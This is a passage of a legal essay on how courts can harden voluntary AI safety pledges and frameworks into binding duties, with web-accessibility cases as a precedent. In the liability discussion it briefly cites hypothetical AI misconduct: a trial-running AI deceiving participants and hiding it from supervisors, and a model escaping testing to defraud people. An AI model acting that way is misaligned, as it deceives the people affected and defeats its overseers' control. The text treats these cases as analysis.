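# How courts turn voluntary technology commitments into binding obligations

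## Voluntary commitments and the ways a court can make them binding

Soft law consists of guidance, codes, pledges and standards that state expected conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. Companies and regulators often use it when a technology moves faster than legislators do, because they can write it quickly and revise it easily. Its weakness is that ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Soft law hardens when it becomes legally enforceable. Legislators can harden it by copying it into a statute, and regulators can do so by turning it into a binding rule. The role of courts is less obvious, since judges do not write standards and can act only on disputes that someone brings to them.

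The question has become pressing for artificial intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems have made many voluntary safety commitments, meaning public promises to follow practices that no law required at the time. Some recent statutes, including California's, require large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. Where those statutes don't apply, whether a developer can drop a promise depends mostly on older, more general law about deception, negligence and the duties of regulators. Website owners, polluters, data companies and manufacturers have already faced claims under that law, and their experience is the best available guide to how far it can hold AI developers to their promises.

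### From pledge to statute

A small electric heater can start a fire if it falls over. A tip-over switch removes much of the danger by cutting the power when the heater is no longer upright. In this example, no law yet mentions such switches.

Suppose five manufacturers publicly pledge that every heater they sell from next year will have a safety switch. If one of them keeps selling heaters without the switch, no official can fine it simply for breaking its word. The pledge is also not normally a contract, because the public gave nothing in exchange for it, but a court may make an exception for someone who reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

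The product safety agency then publishes a document explaining that it considers a heater safe only if it has a tip-over switch. This document is guidance, which is an agency's account of how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion. A US agency can generally issue guidance without asking the public first, so guidance cannot create a new duty. To penalise a manufacturer, the agency would still have to prove a violation of an existing statute or regulation. Many companies follow guidance anyway because it indicates which cases the agency is likely to pursue.

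Meanwhile, engineers from the manufacturers and the testing laboratories meet in the committee of a private standards body and write an industry standard. It specifies the angle at which the switch must act, how quickly it must cut the power and how a laboratory should test it. The law still doesn't require compliance, though a large retailer or an insurer may insist on it. A judge who wanted to know exactly what a good switch does would find a full answer in the standard, which is much more detailed than the pledge or the guidance.

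A regulation, which US lawyers also call a rule, is binding. The agency issues it under a power granted by the legislature, usually through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency proposes a text, takes public comments and gives reasons for the final version. The regulation may copy the industry standard word for word. Once it is in force, a manufacturer that sells a heater without the switch breaks the law, and the agency can seek a penalty even if there has been no fire.

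The legislature can also pass a statute. It might require the tip-over switch by name, but more often it writes a general duty, such as a duty to sell only heaters that are reasonably safe, and leaves someone else to work out the details. An agency can withdraw its guidance quickly and can repeal its regulation after a new rulemaking, but only the legislature can repeal the statute.

### Four routes through the courts

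Suppose the process has stalled with the pledge, the guidance and the industry standard in place but no regulation, and the only statute imposes a general duty of reasonable safety. A court can still make the tip-over switch a legal requirement by any of four routes, which differ in who sues and what the winner gets.

| Route | Who sues | Whom | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statutory duty, with the soft standard as the remedy | People whom the statute protects, or a government enforcer | The company | An injunction to meet the standard; damages or civil penalties if the statute provides for them |
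| Judicial review of a regulator | Affected people, advocacy groups, states or companies | The agency | A deadline for a decision, or the annulment of a decision that the agency must then reconsider |
| Promise as a representation | A consumer protection agency or attorney general; under some laws, customers or investors | The company | An injunction, refunds, damages or civil penalties, depending on the law |
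| Industry standard as evidence of reasonable care | An injured person or the family | The company | Damages, occasionally including punitive damages |

An injunction orders a company to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys risks fines for contempt of court. Damages are money, usually meant to compensate for a loss. Many cases end in neither because the parties settle. If the settlement takes the form of a consent order, it binds the company to stated conduct, with penalties for breach. Consent orders are an important way to make voluntary commitments binding, because a company can agree in one to requirements that no statute spells out. An industry standard can then become compulsory for that company, but not for competitors that didn't sign the order, without a judge having decided that the law required it.

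**General duties.** In the heater case, a customer or an enforcer would argue that a heater without a tip-over switch is not reasonably safe. If the court agrees but only orders the manufacturer to "make your heaters reasonably safe", the parties will soon be back in court arguing about what that means. The court can avoid this by using the industry standard to specify what the manufacturer must do to meet its statutory duty. Defendants object that this amounts to legislation, because nobody warned them that an optional document would apply and the agency could have adopted it but did not. The usual reply is that the statute gave them enough warning of the duty, and that a company that had met the duty in some other way would not be facing an order. That reply is good when the duty is clear and only the means are in doubt, but much weaker when the standard defines the duty itself. This approach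 also requires a legislature to have already passed a general duty.

**Judicial review** is a court's examination of whether a government body acted, or failed to act, within the law. Here the defendant is the agency that never wrote the rule. US courts can compel an agency to take action that it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, and can set aside a decision for which the agency gave no adequate reasons. If the statute obliges the agency to regulate fire hazards, a consumer group can ask the court to set a deadline. If the agency has refused a petition for a heater rule on grounds that the statute does not recognise, the group can ask the court to order it to reconsider. The court will rarely write the rule itself, and an agency ordered to reconsider may give better reasons for the same refusal or issue a rule weaker than the standard. Manufacturers can also use judicial review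 to remove binding obligations, either by challenging a finished rule or by showing that an agency has treated guidance as binding without seeking the public comments that a rule requires.

**Promises as representations.** Suppose one of the five manufacturers prints its pledge on the box but leaves the switch out of the heater. US consumer law forbids deception, which is a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. An enforcer need not show that heaters must have switches, because the violation is misleading consumers about what the heater includes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the federal prohibition, and private citizens cannot sue under it. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and customers can also sue under many of them. Investors have separate rights when false statements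 mislead them about a company's shares.

The wording of the promise decides most of these cases. "This heater has a tip-over switch" is a statement of fact that is either true or false when the company makes it. "We will fit switches next year" is about the future, and is deceptive mainly if the company never meant to do it, had no reasonable basis for saying it, or dropped the plan and let customers go on believing in it. "We care deeply about fire safety" is too vague to disprove. Because deception law lets a company choose what to promise, the company can protect itself by promising less, and it is generally free to abandon a promise for future sales if it says so openly.

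**Reasonable care.** If a heater without a switch burns down a house, the owner can sue the manufacturer for negligence. The owner must prove that the manufacturer took less care than a reasonable company would have taken in the circumstances, and that this failure caused the fire. The industry standard is useful evidence of reasonable care because it records what informed people in the trade thought sensible and shows that the precaution was feasible. It is usually not conclusive, so a jury may decide that a manufacturer who ignored the standard was careful enough, or that the whole trade was careless. A company's internal safety rules can also be used as evidence, though many judges hesitate to treat them as the legal standard because that would penalize the companies that set themselves the strictest rules. An owner who wins receives money for the fire. The court does not order the manufacturer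 to fit switches, but a company that expects to pay for every later fire may fit them anyway.

A private plaintiff in a US federal court must also show standing, which requires a concrete injury, suffered or imminent, that the court can remedy. Alarm about heaters does not by itself meet this requirement.

### What AI developers have promised

A court can hold an AI developer to its own commitments only if someone outside the company can tell whether it kept them. That requires an identifiable act, a company that undertook to do it, and a date or event that triggers it. The main commitments vary a good deal in all three respects.

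In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments at the White House, which they later kept unevenly. They promised to have people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to invest in security for unreleased model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and to develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images. Many of these promises are too loose to test for breach, since spending any amount on security counts as investing in it. The promise to publish a report on each significant new public model, covering its capabilities, limits and safety evaluations, is easier to test because a court can check whether the report exists, although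 the parties could dispute which models are "significant". The companies limited most of the promises to models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, and intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same matters came into force.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies from several countries were the first to sign. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, so outsiders could check whether it had published one on time. The companies also promised to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This is the most drastic of the commitments, but it is hard to breach because each company sets its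 own thresholds and can set them high or define them vaguely.

This process produced frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. A few of these frameworks preceded it. Anthropic calls its plan the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most are conditional. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and commits to specified safeguards once a model has it. These commitments are the most promising material for a plaintiff, because if a company's own tests showed that a model had that capability and the company released it without the safeguards, the company's records could prove that it had contradicted its published plan.

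Yet the developer usually judges both whether the model has crossed the plan's threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can also rewrite the plan. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI, in the April 2025 version of its policy, reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A court would have to establish which version was in force when the model was released, and whether the company had used an exception it had included.

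On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the agreement "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI in general. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes a four-point plan within a self-regulatory framework. The companies agreed to implement "robust internal controls", to work with an independent external auditor who would assess whether the controls were working, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have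 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some of this repeated what the companies were already doing or had already promised.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. When the president listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of the models, he left out the FTC, though this does not reduce the FTC's powers under its own statute. The accord's text would help a defendant more, because it includes the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, so the signatories evidently did not think they were making law.

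As signed, the accord contained little that a company could clearly breach. It used terms such as "robust" without a way to measure them. One provision did describe an outcome. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), staff should have enough authority to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". (Duball's version has "intended ways", presumably a slip.) An intrusion by a model would be visible enough, but companies reportedly promised only to work towards that outcome, and a single intrusion would not prove that a company had failed to do so.

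Deadlines were added on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The December items are the most precisely worded of all the joint commitments. Whether Meta, for example, has hired an auditor by the deadline will have a yes-or-no answer.

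The pledges are precise about hiring but not about results, however. They remain voluntary, and as Stan pointed out, they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The January items are weaker still, since each company writes its own minimum standards and need only aim to hold the meeting. The dates are also harder to treat as the companies' representations because the White House published them, in a statement on its own social media account. An enforcer would want to find each company repeating the dates in its own name before accusing it of misleading the public about them.

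The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, has a different membership. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) initially listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had nine governments, including the newly added Japan, Sierra Leone and United Kingdom, and nine companies, as the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer listed. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI or the United States government.

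In the Call, frontier developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to have "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down any model operations they control, even when the model is still in training or used only inside the company. Neither commitment has a qualifier such as "reasonable". The Call sets no date, but a developer that had no means of shutting down a model in training would be in breach of the second commitment, at least once it had had time to build one. The commitment on outside testing is much more cautious. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that has never admitted outside evaluators could argue that it is keeping to its existing practice. On several other subjects, including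 the removal of safeguards from models whose weights anyone can download, developers only "acknowledge" or "recognize" that something is important. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

One sentence in the Call could acquire legal force. In it, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with the rigorous safety standards that a country's competent authorities have set or recognised. If no authority has set or recognised a standard, the signatories have nothing to comply with. If one has, a company that signed has publicly promised to comply strictly with a document that may itself be soft law, and a regulator or a customer could ask a court whether that promise was true.

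## Three views of what courts can do

Lawyers and social scientists disagree about what a lawsuit over a voluntary commitment could achieve. Some see courts as a main way that soft law becomes binding. Others think courts achieve little unless legislators, regulators or markets are already moving in the same direction. A third group accepts that lawsuits can change what companies do, but thinks the resulting rules are bad.

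### Courts as a source of binding standards

The best-developed argument for the power of litigation concerns privacy policies. In the late 1990s the FTC began to treat a company's failure to follow its own privacy policy as deception. By 2014 the agency had issued more than 170 privacy complaints. It had settled or dropped nearly all of them, and only one had led to a judicial opinion. Solove and Hartzog nevertheless argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the settlements had become "functionally equivalent" to common law, the body of rules that judges build up by following earlier decisions.

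A settlement binds only the company that signs it. But the FTC publishes each complaint together with the order, and privacy lawyers study both to predict what the agency will pursue next. The agency tries to stay consistent with its earlier orders, and many state consumer laws tell courts to look to the FTC's interpretations. Companies that have never dealt with the FTC therefore change their practices too. Companies that do sign are often supervised for a long time. Of the 154 orders that Solove and Hartzog examined, 86 had twenty-year terms.

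The orders also came to require more than companies had specifically promised. When a company had made only a general promise to protect data, the FTC pointed to particular lapses, such as storing data unencrypted or failing to test a product's security. It faulted the advertising company ValueClick for using home-made encryption instead of an industry-standard form. It also acted against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club without relying on any promise, arguing that poor security was itself unfair to customers. Solove and Hartzog compare this to how judges develop a vague duty, making it more specific with each case and gradually turning widespread good practice into the minimum.

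The privacy orders are a little odd as an example of judicial power, since an agency did nearly all the work. Judges mattered mainly because one would have decided the case if the company had refused to settle. The orders are good evidence that a general law can make promises and industry norms binding without new legislation, provided a determined enforcer uses it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would rely on injury suits instead. A developer that releases a dangerous model keeps the profits while other people bear most of the risk. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that the law should make the developer pay for the harm, which he does not think current law does well enough. (Tort law covers civil wrongs, including negligence.) A victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and not building the model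 does not count as one. He therefore favours strict liability, under which the developer pays however careful it was. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his research, suggests that they could extend it to training and deploying unpredictable AI systems. Negligence law rewards developers for adopting known safety measures, and strict liability also gives them a reason to look for new ones.

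Catastrophes are a harder problem, because no company could pay for one and the worst might leave no court to sue in. Weil proposes charging for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. Suppose the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, which Weil would add as punitive damages of $20 million for each participant.

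That award would be 200 times the compensation, and courts have been reluctant to approve high multiples. Punitive damages also currently require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that did not happen. State courts can change these rules, but Weil thinks legislatures are more likely to do so. He also prefers legislation, because a court cannot announce its policy before a case arrives, and he warns readers not to mistake his proposal for "an argument for judge-made law". He admits the scheme would work badly if few small accidents came before a large one. It would also do little to make voluntary standards themselves binding, since under strict liability a developer pays whether or not it followed them.

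Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) give voluntary standards much more weight, arguing in *Catastrophic Liability* that they "already carry legal force". In a negligence case, a victim's lawyer could point to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as a description of what a careful developer would have done, even if few developers followed it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk, even though most tugs did not have one. They add that developers can benefit too, since research among judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry found that good records of safety decisions can reduce a company's liability.

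"Legal force" is too strong a term for what is usually only evidence of reasonable care. Elsewhere, Kierans and colleagues write more cautiously of "potential legal weight". The tugboat case should also worry companies that do follow their industry's standards, because it suggests that compliance is not a complete defence.

### Courts as dependent on legislatures and agencies

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg is the best-known sceptic. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), he examined what changed after celebrated court victories on civil rights, abortion and women's rights, and included shorter studies of the environment and other subjects. He found much less change than most lawyers assumed, and concluded that US courts "can almost never be effective producers of significant social reform".

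Rosenberg identified three constraints. Constitutional rights are limited, so judges cannot act on many of the claims that reformers would like to bring. Judges are not independent enough of the other branches of government. They also lack the tools to design a policy and make sure that people carry it out. But he did not think that courts always fail. As Epstein (1991), in a review of *The Hollow Hope*, set out his argument, a court can produce significant change if all of these conditions hold:

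- There is ample precedent for the change.
- Substantial numbers in Congress support it, and so does the executive.
- Some citizens support it, or at least few oppose it.

Even then, the court needs one of four kinds of practical help. Other people may reward those who comply, or they may penalize those who refuse. It may be possible to carry out the decision through the market. Or the officials whose cooperation the court needs may already want to act, and can use its order to obtain resources or political cover.

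Abortion illustrates the role of the market. The number of legal abortions was already rising before the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and private clinics could respond to the ruling without waiting for officials. But legal abortion remained much less common in conservative states, where the ruling should have made the most difference. In the third edition of his book (2023), Rosenberg interpreted the Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage as extending nationwide a change that the public and political elites increasingly favoured.

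*Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts* (Dixon, 2024) reviewed that edition and collected the main objections to its thesis. Mark Tushnet questioned the period over which Rosenberg judged success, since social change can be slow and uneven. Malcolm Feeley observed that a change can matter even if it disappoints the people who sued for it. Michael McCann pointed to indirect effects, such as encouraging people to organise, though Rosenberg found little increase in media and public attention when he looked for it. The most relevant objection for soft law comes from Peter Schuck and others, who argued that Rosenberg overlooked how courts and politicians influence each other. If an agency writes a rule because it lost a lawsuit, both the agency and the court deserve some of the credit. Dixon adds that a court that wants a government to act will often need to set a concrete deadline and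 monitor progress.

Rosenberg's cases also differ from most disputes over voluntary commitments. School desegregation, for example, depended on officials across the country cooperating, whereas a judge who orders one company to keep its promise can fine that company until it complies. His conditions apply more directly to judicial review, where the court must rely on an agency to carry out its ruling.

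Even the leading advocates of the FTC's approach have moved some way towards this view. After the FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook, Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove argued in *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (2019) that the agency would need help from Congress.

Others think that AI commitments will become binding mainly through industry practice and then legislation. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, describes such commitments as an early stage of ordinary regulation. First a company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did. Companies and governments then agree on broader goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. If the practices work, they spread through the industry, and if some companies refuse to adopt them, the government can make them compulsory. Wildeford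 compares this to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and federal regulators later built on them. The voluntary stage is useful because it gives legislators evidence about which requirements are workable.

Wildeford expects binding regulation to constrain AI companies more than courts will, though he accepts that a practice which experts endorse and most companies follow can become the basis of a negligence suit. He is unsure whether regulation will arrive in time, because AI may not have the decades that aviation had to develop its standards. Until it does, a company that keeps an expensive promise may lose ground to one that doesn't, and any company can withdraw, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped its 2018 commitment not to develop AI for weapons. Legislators have also tended to learn from disasters. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a collapse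 killed 78 people in 1911, but this way of learning would be impossible if a disaster killed everyone.

### Courts as the wrong instrument

Critics of "regulation by litigation" object that it produces rules that no legislature has voted on and no agency has put out for public comment. A government or a group of private lawyers threatens a company with losses so large that it will not risk a trial, and the company agrees to new rules for its future conduct. Viscusi (2002), in *Regulation through Litigation*, called such suits a "financial lever" and argued that policies negotiated under this pressure involve less public input and accountability than government regulation.

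The standard example is the 1998 settlement between 46 US states and the largest cigarette companies, which restricted the companies' marketing and required them to pay the states large sums. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, found that most of these payments worked like an excise tax, although the settlement avoided the usual procedures for imposing taxes and making regulations. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2008), in *Regulation by Litigation*, studied the tobacco cases alongside suits over asbestos and silica dust and a federal case against diesel engine manufacturers. They concluded that litigation is an inappropriate way to set substantive rules. According to the Federalist Society's announcement of a discussion of their book, they think litigation attracts regulators and activists because it is an "undemocratic shortcut". Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst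 instead blamed judicial review for driving the US car safety regulator away from writing rules.

Luff (2015), in *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation*, replied that critics should compare litigation with the available alternatives, such as agency regulation or the market. He argued that, on tobacco, courts had been better at producing technical information and had avoided the barriers that other institutions faced. This reply is fair where a legislature or agency has long failed to act, but less persuasive where one is already writing a rule.

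The FTC's privacy orders are also rules made by settlement, but they only partly fit the critics' description. Most of the companies paid nothing, so they can hardly have settled to avoid ruin, and the FTC accepts public comments for thirty days before it makes an order final. But outsiders have no part in the negotiations, and Solove and Hartzog concede that the agency could bully a small company to influence larger ones. In *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, Rybnicek and Wright (2014) replied to Solove and Hartzog that the case-by-case method had failed and that the FTC should issue formal guidelines. They wrote mainly about the agency's power over unfair competition, but their criticism was notable because Wright was an FTC commissioner at the time.

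Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, made a related case against tort suits over AI and proposed a replacement. He opposes making developers liable for their customers' misuse, though he accepts that they should be liable for their own accidents, for instance if a model escapes during testing and defrauds people. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company whose network the fraudster used, and Ball expects AI to be at least as fundamental a technology as the telephone. Negligence depends on which harms a company could reasonably have foreseen, but because intelligence is involved in everything people do, he sees no clear limit to what an AI developer could foresee. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. If legislators leave the matter to tort law, judges and juries with no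 particular expertise will write the first standards, in whichever cases happen to reach them.

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a commission to license private regulators. A developer could choose to join one, which would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer about once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort for its customers' misuse unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private regulator was negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. This is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. The plan would not change liability under consumer protection statutes, so an enforcer could still pursue a certified developer for deceptive safety promises.

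Ball expects certification to help developers win corporate customers, but its main attraction is protection from tort suits. His plan therefore depends on the lawsuits it would replace, since that protection is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be sued. He and Weil are also closer than their proposals suggest. In Weil's clinical trial example, the AI system deceives the people who deployed it. Ball's protection might not apply there, because the deception is not obviously customer misuse. They disagree more about expertise. Weil points out that a regulator also has to estimate an AI system's risks, and has to do it earlier, whereas a jury can learn from how the system failed.

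### Six questions to test the views

The views differ on six questions. Some of the predictions below extend these writers' arguments to questions they did not discuss.

| Question | Courts drive hardening | Courts need legislatures and agencies | Courts are the wrong instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a court act before a standard exists? | Yes. It applies a general duty, and later cases supply the detail. | Rarely with much effect, unless precedent is clear and someone else can carry out the decision. | Yes, but companies learn the rule only after breaking it, and courts disagree about what it is. |
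| Can a court move an unwilling regulator? | Yes, if a statute requires the regulator to act. | Only if it has political support or officials want cover. Otherwise the regulator delays or writes a weak rule. | Sometimes, but the litigants' priorities replace the public's, or the regulator retreats from making rules. |
| Is a promise enforceable as such? | Yes, if breaking it misleads people. Enforcers then move on to duties that the company never promised. | Only to a limited extent. A company can withdraw its promise until a statute makes it compulsory. | Yes, in cases of real deception, but settlements add duties that no legislature approved. |
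| Do industry standards fix the duty of care? | They strongly influence it, though a court can demand more. Under strict liability they don't matter. | They guide courts, but only a statute or regulation settles the matter. | No. Juries are unpredictable, so a statute should protect companies that meet a certified standard. |
| Does enforceability make companies promise less? | Their wording becomes vaguer, but enforcers fill the gaps, and good safety records still help in court. | Yes, as long as making the promise is optional. | Yes, unless companies receive legal protection in return. |
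| Can courts act before a catastrophe? | Yes, indirectly, if companies expect to pay for near misses. | Not reliably. Legislators or regulators have to set rules in advance. | No. Tort suits come too late and too haphazardly, so regular audits are better. |

The predictions in the last column are the hardest to test because these critics object mainly to how courts make rules, so a successful lawsuit does not prove them wrong. Evidence in their favour would include conflicting rulings on the same conduct, or settlements that impose important duties without input from the people affected.

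The order of events matters most for the other two views. If an agency refused to regulate for years and then wrote a strong rule soon after losing in court, with no change in its political support, that would count against Rosenberg's view. If it wrote the rule only after a new government took office, his view would explain the rule better.

Some evidence already exists on the fifth question. Solove and Hartzog reported that privacy policies had, if anything, become vaguer as lawyers tried to avoid specific commitments, even as the FTC's demands became more detailed. The sixth question is the hardest to settle from past experience, because neither websites nor consumer products have posed a risk of catastrophe on the scale that worries Weil. Older cases can still help show whether companies take more care when they expect to be sued.

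## Web accessibility: enforcing a duty before a technical standard exists

Web accessibility is a good test of whether a court can enforce a general duty when no regulator has specified what it requires. In 1990 Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which bans discrimination against disabled people. Title II covers state and local governments, and Title III covers businesses that serve the public, such as shops and restaurants. Neither title mentions websites, which hardly existed at the time. The Justice Department writes regulations under both titles but issued no technical rule for websites until 2024.

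A technical standard had existed since 1999, when the World Wide Web Consortium, a private standards body, published the first version of its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Many blind people browse with a screen reader, software that turns a page into speech or braille. It reads the page in sequence, so it depends on text and labels in the underlying code. A picture needs a written description, a box on a form needs a label, and headings let the user skip to the right part of the page. If the "pay now" button has no label, a blind customer may be unable to buy anything. WCAG turns these needs into testable criteria for developers. Lawyers and regulators usually refer to Level AA, the middle of three levels, which includes everything in Level A.

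### From Target to Domino's

In 2006 the National Federation of the Blind sued the retailer Target because blind customers could not use its website with screen readers. Target argued that the Americans with Disabilities Act covered only its physical stores. A federal trial judge in California disagreed, reasoning that the Act protects access to a store's services even when they are provided outside the building. The Federation could therefore sue over website features that affected customers' use of the stores, but not over features unconnected with the stores.

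Target settled in 2008. It agreed to pay $6 million to blind customers in California, meet accessibility guidelines attached to the settlement, and let the Federation monitor the website. The guidelines became a binding technical standard for Target, although no judge had decided whether its website broke the law.

The Justice Department had said since 1996 that the ADA applied to websites. In July 2010 it announced that it was considering detailed rules for governments and businesses, and asked the public which standard to adopt and how much compliance would cost. It later split the project in two, and in 2016 published further questions about government websites only. On 26 December 2017, under a new administration, it withdrew both projects, saying it was still evaluating whether specific standards were "necessary and appropriate".

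Guillermo Robles, a blind man, tried at least twice to order a customised pizza online from a nearby Domino's, but his screen reader did not work with its website or app. He sued in September 2016 and asked the court to order Domino's to comply with WCAG 2.0, the version then in general use. The trial judge accepted that the ADA covered the website and the app but dismissed the case in March 2017, because the Department of Justice had promised guidance on websites and never provided it.

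Domino's made two arguments for dismissal. The first was that it lacked fair notice. Constitutional due process bars the government from punishing people under a law so vague that they cannot tell what it requires. Domino's said it could not have known that it had to follow a private body's optional guidelines, and that no regulation told it how else to make a website accessible. The second argument relied on primary jurisdiction, a doctrine that lets a court pause or dismiss a case so that an expert agency can decide a technical question first.

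The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both arguments and revived the case. Writing for the court in *Robles v. Domino's Pizza*, Owens (2019) said the Constitution entitled the company to "fair notice of its legal duties, not a blueprint for compliance". The ADA had required "full and equal enjoyment" of a business's services since 1990, and existing regulations required effective communication with disabled customers. Those terms were flexible, but courts had applied them many times. Domino's had also known since at least 1996, from the Department's public position, that the duty covered its website.

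The court treated WCAG as a possible remedy, not as the basis for liability. To win, Robles had to show that Domino's website denied blind customers effective communication and equal use of the restaurants' services. If he succeeded, the trial judge could then order compliance with WCAG to correct the violation. Owens contrasted this with an earlier case in which a court had ordered a cinema chain to rebuild theatres to match the Department's reading of an ambiguous regulation, although many of the theatres predated that reading. Domino's had not claimed that its website predated 1996.

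Under this approach, the legal test is whether disabled customers have equal access. A website can therefore fail some WCAG criteria and still be lawful if the failures don't stop anyone from using it, while meeting every criterion doesn't guarantee that it is lawful. Companies gain less certainty from following WCAG than they would from following a regulation, even though a judge is likely to order them to follow WCAG if they lose.

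The court's answer on fair notice is more convincing about Domino's duty to provide access than about how the company had to provide it. After Robles sued, Domino's began displaying a telephone number for customers with screen readers. In 2003, the Department of Justice had told state and local governments that a staffed telephone line might satisfy the ADA, though it doubted that one would give equal access. Its 2022 guidance no longer offered this alternative, and in 2024 it rejected the idea. A company reading only the older guidance could reasonably have thought that a good telephone service was enough. The Ninth Circuit left that possibility open, holding only that the existence of a telephone number, without evidence of how well it worked, could not end the case.

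The Department's withdrawal of its rulemaking weakened Domino's primary jurisdiction argument. The doctrine exists to save time, and there was no longer any agency process to wait for. If the court had deferred to the Department, Robles could not have enforced his rights until it restarted and finished its rulemaking. Judges could themselves decide whether communication was "effective", with help from expert witnesses if necessary.

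The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2019. In 2021, nearly five years after Robles sued, the trial judge found that Domino's website violated the ADA and ordered the company to make it comply with WCAG 2.0. The court enforced the ADA's general duty without any technical regulation, and its order made an optional standard compulsory for one company.

### Winn-Dixie and the limits of the duty

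A similar case in Florida ended differently. Juan Carlos Gil, who is blind, could not use the website of the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie. Customers could not buy groceries on the website, but they could refill prescriptions for collection and link digital coupons to their loyalty cards. In 2017, after a trial, a federal judge found that the website violated the ADA and ordered Winn-Dixie to make it conform to WCAG 2.0. Owens cited this ruling as one of many that agreed with the Ninth Circuit's approach.

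The Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed the trial judge's decision in April 2021 by two votes to one. The majority held that a website is not itself a "place of public accommodation", because Congress had listed only physical places. It also held that this website did not prevent Gil from using the stores, since he could refill prescriptions and redeem coupons in person. In December 2021 the same court withdrew its decision because the trial judge's order had expired before the appeal court ruled, which had ended the live dispute. The withdrawal meant the case left no binding precedent.

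Neither court based its decision on whether WCAG was a suitable standard. Winn-Dixie won, temporarily, because the general duty did not cover its website. The Ninth Circuit's ruling was similarly limited because it depended on the link between Domino's website and its restaurants. A business with no physical premises can therefore escape the duty in California, while most federal trial judges in New York have held that the ADA covers such businesses. Nakata (2026), in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, found that outcomes also depended on location in that month's decisions, none of which made new law.

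### More lawsuits, slightly better websites

Plaintiffs' lawyers responded to these differences. Launey and Vu (2026), lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that defends businesses, counted website accessibility suits in federal courts by searching a database of filings and checking the results by hand.

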